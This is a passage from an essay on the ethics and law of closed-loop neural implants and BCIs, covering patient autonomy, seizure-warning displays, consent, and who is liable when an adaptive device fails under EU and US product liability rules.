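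Most of the reply's references concern adaptive stimulation and impulsivity in Parkinson's disease. One of them, a 2004 study by Witt and colleagues, found that stimulating the subthalamic nucleus impaired patients' ability to hold back a response. If constant stimulation makes a patient more impulsive, a device that reduces it when she doesn't need it might leave her with more self-control, even though she never sees or approves what the device does.

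Ligthart and colleagues similarly argue that a closed-loop device interferes less with a person's mind than a drug or stimulator that acts around the clock, because it acts only at particular times. A patient who is out of the loop may therefore have less autonomy than she would in it, but more than she has with her existing treatment. Most patients in Busch and colleagues' study chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, which fits this idea, but they may have chosen it because it helped them move better. A more direct test would compare how well the same patients can hold back a response under adaptive and continuous stimulation.

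### Devices that restore speech and movement

Kellmeyer and colleagues are more confident about BCIs for communication and movement. They judged that the BCIs of 2016 strengthened patients' autonomy more than they undermined it, because the devices gave severely impaired people back some control. They could cite few in-depth studies of long-term use. One described a locked-in patient whose quality of life improved when she could paint with a BCI at home. Even so, the claim is easy to accept in the case of patients who have no other way to communicate, such as the locked-in patient with the speller.

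The benefit is smaller for people who have alternatives. In *What is it like to use a BCI?*, Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020) interviewed nine people with physical impairments who had used a BCI in research. Eight had managed to operate it, but only a few of them saw it as a viable alternative to the technology they already had. Most could still move some part of their body and control other equipment better that way. Several valued the training mainly for the social contact or the chance to contribute to research.

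All eight felt that they were the ones acting. They saw the BCI as a tool, and it usually did what they intended, in about 95% of cases by one man's estimate. They tended to blame themselves when it failed. Two men assumed that they had not concentrated enough, though one later wondered whether the measurement had been at fault. Their sense of agency may therefore have extended to the machine's errors, which is almost the reverse of Gilbert's worry. All eight had taken part in experimental studies, and Kögel and colleagues found most of them through research teams or other participants. People who gave up on BCIs early may therefore be missing from the sample.

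Restored abilities can also strain relationships, which Kellmeyer and his co-authors call the "burden of normality". Their example is brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. As the disease slowly progresses, a partner becomes the caregiver and often the legal guardian. If stimulation then suddenly reverses the disability, the couple may have to rearrange their roles, and some couples have divorced. They say this is uncommon and that no BCI can undo a locked-in patient's disability, but they expect that regaining a voice could cause similar stress. Such stress would result from the patient's greater autonomy and wouldn't show that the device had failed to help. A woman who can finally disagree with her guardian has more say in her life, even though her marriage may become harder.

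### How much patients have been asked since 2016

Kellmeyer and his co-authors wanted future trials of neural implants to include in-depth interviews and focus groups. Clinical researchers have mostly not done this. In *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (2025), Haag, Starke and colleagues reviewed 66 clinical studies and found just one with a dedicated ethical assessment. None explicitly discussed patients' self-determination or evaluated how the devices affect identity. Only 15 measured quality of life after treatment.

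Of the 66 studies, 41 included reports from patients or families, but these dealt mainly with side effects, tolerability and seizure counts. None of the 66 covered the seizure-advisory system, so the review's count leaves out work such as Gilbert's interviews. Even so, about a dozen interviews about warning lights and BCIs are a modest response to the request.

People with responsive or adaptive stimulators could tell us the most about the silent setting, but Haag and colleagues found only fragmentary reports from them. In some studies patients did not notice the system, while in others they could tell whether it was on. One patient with tremor chose not to activate his stimulator because he worried about repeated surgery to replace the battery.

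The review is also relevant to the concern about mental health raised in the 2016 paper. In one long-term study of responsive stimulation for epilepsy, 9.8% of participants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, most of whom had a history of depression. A comparison with sham treatment, in which patients had the implant but received no stimulation, found no significant difference. The stimulation may therefore not be the cause, but these patients need close monitoring either way.

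Researchers working on adaptive deep brain stimulation share some of the ethicists' concerns. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* reports that 57% of those interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. One researcher thought that automatic adjustment would trouble psychiatric patients more, because people see a tremor as a malfunction but their mood as part of who they are. That is plausible, but it is a guess about how patients would feel.

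Forecasting has since moved beyond the traffic light. *Seizure Risk Forecasted Days in Advance with Brain Implant Data* (Weiler, 2020) describes how researchers in San Francisco, Bern and Geneva used recordings from NeuroPace's implant to forecast seizure risk several days ahead. A patient who learns on Monday that Thursday is risky has time to think and plan, unlike one whose alarm goes off while she is on a ladder. The evidence is still limited. A review, *Automated algorithms for seizure forecast*, found 18 studies with a median of 12 patients each, and at least four used data from the Melbourne trial. But the NeuroPace implant already stimulates without alerting the patient, so researchers could add a forecast for some months, withhold it for others, and ask the same patients which they prefer.

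## Who answers when the device fails?

Kellmeyer and colleagues ask who would end up in court if a seizure implant missed a seizure and the patient fell off her bicycle, hurting someone else. It could be the patient, the programmer, the company, or the regulator that authorised the device. Each has a defence. The patient didn't know a seizure was coming. The programmer wrote the learning algorithm, but not the rule it had learned before the accident. The company tested the implant, and the regulator judged it on the evidence available. Kellmeyer and colleagues fear that responsibility could be so widely shared that nobody can hold any one of them to account. Their list leaves out the clinician, who sets the thresholds in today's brain stimulators.

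In his blog post, Kellmeyer suggests that a patient who hands decisions to a device may become less accountable to the same degree, and he asks who or what becomes accountable instead. But accountability doesn't always have to pass to someone or something else. If someone with no history of epilepsy has a first seizure while cycling and hits a pedestrian, most people would call it an accident and blame nobody. Harm with nobody to blame is therefore not enough to create an accountability gap. A gap is most plausible when a device has taken over a decision that a person would otherwise have had to answer for, or when people have come to rely on the device.

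### The defibrillator

The paper's real-life example is the implanted defibrillator. In observational studies, up to 13% of patients received unnecessary shocks because the algorithm had misread their heart rhythm. The patient cannot stop the shock, so Kellmeyer and his co-authors conclude that she cannot be accountable for what the device does. They call the question of liability "largely unresolved".

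They took the 13% from a review of subcutaneous defibrillators, whose wire runs under the skin instead of into the heart. According to *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up*, 13.1% of patients in an early trial of that device had an inappropriate shock within a year. Two later studies found 3.1% and 6.7%, though the study that found 3.1% excluded patients who had already survived a dangerous arrhythmia. The registry study *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* found 7.1% for a newer type with its wire outside the heart and blood vessels.

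A current estimate for these two types is therefore about 3% to 7% in the first year. Over a longer period, the old figure is still accurate. In *Long-term outcomes of subcutaneous implantable cardioverter defibrillators*, Clementy, Anselme and colleagues (2025) followed 4,924 French patients who received the device between 2012 and 2019, and 13.8% had an inappropriate shock within five years. In about 1% of the patients with inappropriate shocks, the shock set off a dangerous rhythm, and one of them died. Ineffective shocks and undetected arrhythmias were much rarer, at 0.2%. It is probably better for the device to give unnecessary shocks more often than it misses arrhythmias, since a missed arrhythmia can kill within minutes.

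Settings matter as well as hardware. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* (AbuBaha, Barqawi et al., 2026) describes a trial of 1,500 patients in which clinicians programmed some defibrillators to wait longer before treating, or to treat only faster rhythms. The share of patients who received at least one inappropriate treatment, either a shock or a burst of pacing, fell from 20% to about 4%. Patients whose devices treated only faster rhythms also died at less than half the rate of those with conventional settings.

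The defibrillator is therefore a weaker example of an accountability gap than Kellmeyer and his co-authors suggest. It follows preset rules, its makers know roughly how often it will misfire, and a person chooses the settings. A clinician who ignored the trial and left a patient on the old settings would have to answer for it. Even a well-made and well-programmed device will sometimes deliver a needless shock. In that case, quite possibly nobody did anything wrong, and the remaining question is who should bear the loss.

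### Red light, false green and no light

Kellmeyer and his co-authors see a trade-off with the seizure implant, since a patient in the loop gains responsibility along with autonomy. Ligthart and colleagues examine this claim through the case of a convicted offender whose implant one day fails to suppress his sexual arousal. Their reasoning extends fairly easily to a cyclist who has a seizure and injures a pedestrian.

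Suppose first that the cyclist's display showed red and she kept riding. On Kellmeyer's view, she may be morally and legally accountable because she did not act on the warning. Ligthart and colleagues agree that someone who ignores what the device communicates should answer for that decision. Neither group specifies how accurate the warning must be, but it would hardly be careless to ignore a light as unreliable as the worst one in the Melbourne trial. She would also need to have had enough time to stop before she could be held accountable.

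If the display had shown green, the 2016 paper's two statements of the trade-off would lead to different conclusions about the cyclist. The paper doesn't work through this case. Under the first statement, a patient is accountable if she fails to adjust to the risk the device indicates, which doesn't describe this cyclist. Under the second, a patient is more responsible for outcomes the further she is in the loop. The first is the better rule, because the second, taken literally, would make the cyclist more responsible than a patient with no display, although neither of them knew a seizure was coming.

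Ligthart and colleagues reach the same result more directly. They argue that if a user could reasonably rely on the device, an unforeseeable failure that leads to an offence should reduce her accountability, and that the error has in any case put her out of the loop. They also argue that reliance creates a new impairment, because she can no longer predict how the device, and so her own mind, will behave. This is their reply to the objection that a failed device merely returns its user to her earlier condition, in which she may have been fully accountable. The cyclist's case supports them, since she might have stayed at home without the green light.

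"Unforeseeable" is ambiguous here. If the manual lists the green light as 98% reliable, a miss is foreseeable in general, though not on that particular ride. If a court treated general foreseeability as enough, nobody could rely on any warning system. A better question is whether it was reasonable to rely on this light for this activity. A 98% reliable green light might justify a bicycle ride but not driving a school bus.

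In the last version, the implant has no display. Kellmeyer and his co-authors give the cyclist some responsibility for consenting to the system and its consequences, but none for any particular seizure. Ligthart and colleagues also think it is far from clear that the user is criminally accountable, especially when she is out of the loop. But the cyclist knows she has epilepsy. If she still has a seizure most weeks and her neurologist has advised her not to cycle, she can be held responsible for getting on the bicycle, regardless of what her implant displays.

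The trade-off also means a patient could choose the silent setting to avoid blame, and so lose the information that might have protected the pedestrian. But blaming everyone who turns the warnings off would be unfair to patients like the fictional Maya. It seems better to ask whether a patient took reasonable care given what she knew, and whether she had a good reason for not knowing more.

### Consent that has to continue

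Kellmeyer and his co-authors think a patient who stays in the loop can also give stronger "ongoing consent". If she sees what her implant is doing, she can keep agreeing to it, instead of agreeing only once before the operation. They connect this to the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 principles for research on people, which require informed and voluntary consent.

In their argument, consent permits the treatment and gives the patient some responsibility for the consequences. That responsibility needs limits. A patient who accepts a known risk of needless shocks has agreed to live with that risk, but she has not excused a company that could have reduced it cheaply.

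Using a device for years may also change what a patient would agree to. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, discuss people who join a trial understanding that surgeons will remove the implant when the trial ends. Some of them come to depend on the implant and to experience it as part of themselves. One woman, Patient R, lost her seizure-predicting implant against her will. She described what she had lost as "a part of me" that nothing could replace. Zhao and Lin argue that consent can be valid when a patient gives it but lack the authority to justify removal years later, because the patient could not have known beforehand what living with the device would be like.

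One objection is that people often bind their future selves, as in an advance directive about medical care. Zhao and Lin reply that doctors do not normally enforce an advance directive against a competent patient who has changed her mind. That seems right, but it makes their argument less novel, since a surgeon would ordinarily need her fresh consent to operate. More usefully, they propose separating leaving a study from giving up the implant, so that a participant could withdraw and keep the device with continued support. Someone would have to maintain the device and pay for its upkeep, and they find no provision for this in China's guidelines, although China approved an invasive BCI for clinical use in March 2026. Their evidence is a handful of cases and interviews, and they do not estimate how common such attachment to an implant is.

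Attachment to a device doesn't make its errors the patient's fault. Some BCI users blame themselves when the device gets a command wrong, and Zhao and Lin read this as a sign that it has become part of how those users act. But feeling that something is part of you doesn't give you control over it, just as having epilepsy in your own brain doesn't let you control your seizures.

### When nobody could have foreseen it

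A learning implant makes it harder to blame the people who built it. Ligthart and colleagues explain that a person can be held criminally liable for someone else's act only if they had the power to control whether that act, or similar acts, took place, and accepted it. An offence also normally requires intention or negligence. But by definition, even the maker of a self-learning device cannot completely foresee how it will adapt. Ligthart and colleagues therefore doubt that a court could establish foresight and control, and conclude that neither the user nor the manufacturer is automatically accountable.

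Even if a company can't foresee a particular pulse, it can foresee that a learning implant will sometimes learn something harmful, so releasing one without limits could itself be negligent. AbuBaha and colleagues describe a possible design for a heart device in which the learning algorithm proposes an action and a second program with fixed rules blocks anything outside approved bounds before it reaches the patient. The device also logs when and why it acted. After an accident, investigators could then check whether the bounds were wrong, whether the second program failed, and which people were responsible for each. An engineer who sets how much the device may decide on its own (the "meta-autonomy" of design) can at least answer for that choice.

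Some harm will remain that nobody could reasonably have prevented. There may then be no one to blame morally, and usually no one will be criminally liable either, because criminal law normally requires fault. This part of the gap may be no more troubling than the blameless accident of a first seizure. In civil law, however, a court can order someone to pay without finding that they did anything wrong.

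### Liability without fault

Strict product liability makes a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the company took all reasonable care. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly extends this liability to software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. Germany's parliament passed a modernised product liability law in October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

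A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider its failure to do so, a rule that seems to fit a seizure implant well.

Several provisions are directly relevant to the concerns raised in 2016. When more than one company is liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, leaving the companies to divide responsibility among themselves. A consent form cannot limit a manufacturer's liability. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But if technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once she shows that it is likely, though the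 company can try to rebut the presumption. The company also cannot avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after sale if the cause was software still under its control.

Whom the injured pedestrian could sue depends on the version of the cycling accident. If the light was correctly red, the warning system worked and the pedestrian would probably have to sue the cyclist under ordinary national law. If the light was falsely green, or the implant was a silent one, the pedestrian could sue the manufacturer. A single missed seizure would not prove a defect, since nobody is entitled to expect an implant to stop every seizure. If a court did find a defect, the cyclist's carelessness could reduce what the manufacturer owed her for her injuries, but not what it owed the pedestrian.

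Some gaps remain. A company can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. A harmful behaviour that no available test could have revealed might qualify, but one that merely surprised the engineers would not. Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, though people may carry an implant in their heads for decades. The list of liable parties does not include the clinician who programs the implant, so national law still governs programming mistakes. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want them back, while a leading centre-right member considers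 existing AI law sufficient.

American law takes almost the opposite approach for the most closely regulated devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery, the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims over the safety of devices with premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route to market. Claims that a company broke the FDA's requirements can still proceed. NeuroPace's implant has premarket approval. A patient harmed by an approved implant that met every federal requirement may therefore have no claim against the manufacturer, even if everyone knows what went wrong. A more predictable algorithm would not close that gap, because it comes from a decision about who may sue.

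In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" for algorithms that change after approval. The company sets out which changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new application. Investigators could compare the device's later behaviour with the plan. The plan might also help the company in court, if judges treated the planned changes as part of the approved design. AbuBaha and colleagues note that most AI tools the FDA has cleared are narrow, and that the approval routes do not yet cover adaptive closed-loop behaviour.

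### From the task force to the Ethics Council

Kellmeyer and colleagues did not propose a liability rule. They wanted an independent international task force to work out an ethical and legal framework, and left open whether its rules should be binding. They based the proposal on the "deliberative democracy" of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that laws are legitimate if the people they affect could agree to them after open public discussion. Patients' representatives would sit alongside doctors, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and members of the public, locally and at international meetings, and the task force would set up focus groups. Kellmeyer and colleagues wanted to avoid "expertocratic" rules written without the most vulnerable patients, and pointed to the 2015 International Summit on Human Gene Editing as a similar effort.

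Discussion could settle in advance who should pay for an accident and how much risk patients will accept for which benefits, although it cannot establish who caused the accident. Habermas's model depends on people exchanging reasons, but some of the patients Kellmeyer and his co-authors most want to include cannot speak. They would need time, communication aids and perhaps a brain-computer interface to take part on equal terms.

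No task force quite like this seems to have followed. Kellmeyer already belonged to the Rapid Action Task Force of the International Neuroethics Society, but that is a group within a professional society. In 2017 he, Fins and Mitchell published *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* in *Nature* with Rafael Yuste, Sara Goering and others. The four priorities, which did not include accountability, were privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias.

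In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, the nearest thing to an international framework. In *Mentale Integrität und Vulnerabilität als ethische Herausforderungen bei Neurotechnologien*, his slides for a public hearing of the German Ethics Council on 19 March 2026, Kellmeyer (2026) lists the recommendation's aims as protecting mental integrity, mental privacy and autonomy, and widening access. He also presents the criticism that it fits poorly with the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, and that the wider debate still tends to treat disability as something to repair.

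In his advice to the council, he still emphasises consent but makes it more practical. For medical devices he recommends consent in stages, with trusted people involved where necessary and fresh consent when a patient's capacity fluctuates. He would allow home use only with professional supervision and monitoring for harm. He also proposes a "mental impact assessment", in which assessors score a device from 0 to 3 on each of several dimensions. A total of 11 to 16 would require independent assessment, clinical and ethical oversight, a register and follow-up. A total of 17 or more, or a single "red flag" such as manipulative use, would mean the device is banned or allowed only under narrow exceptions. For implants with no medical purpose, he suggests a moratorium until their effects and the necessary safeguards are clear.

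The participatory part of the 2016 proposal continues on a smaller scale in PRIVETDIS, a research project in which people with disabilities work as co-researchers and help write the interview questions. Kellmeyer now argues for going "beyond participation" to research that communities organise and lead themselves.

In his slides, Kellmeyer recommends that states create legal remedies for harm to mental integrity, including loss of autonomy caused by brain stimulation or the processing of brain data. This bears on the accountability gap, though the slides do not use that term. The European Union's directive already covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. It would probably not cover a patient whose implant left her healthy but less able to run her own life, but Kellmeyer's remedy could give her a claim. The slides do not specify whether the clinician, the manufacturer or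 the state would have to pay.
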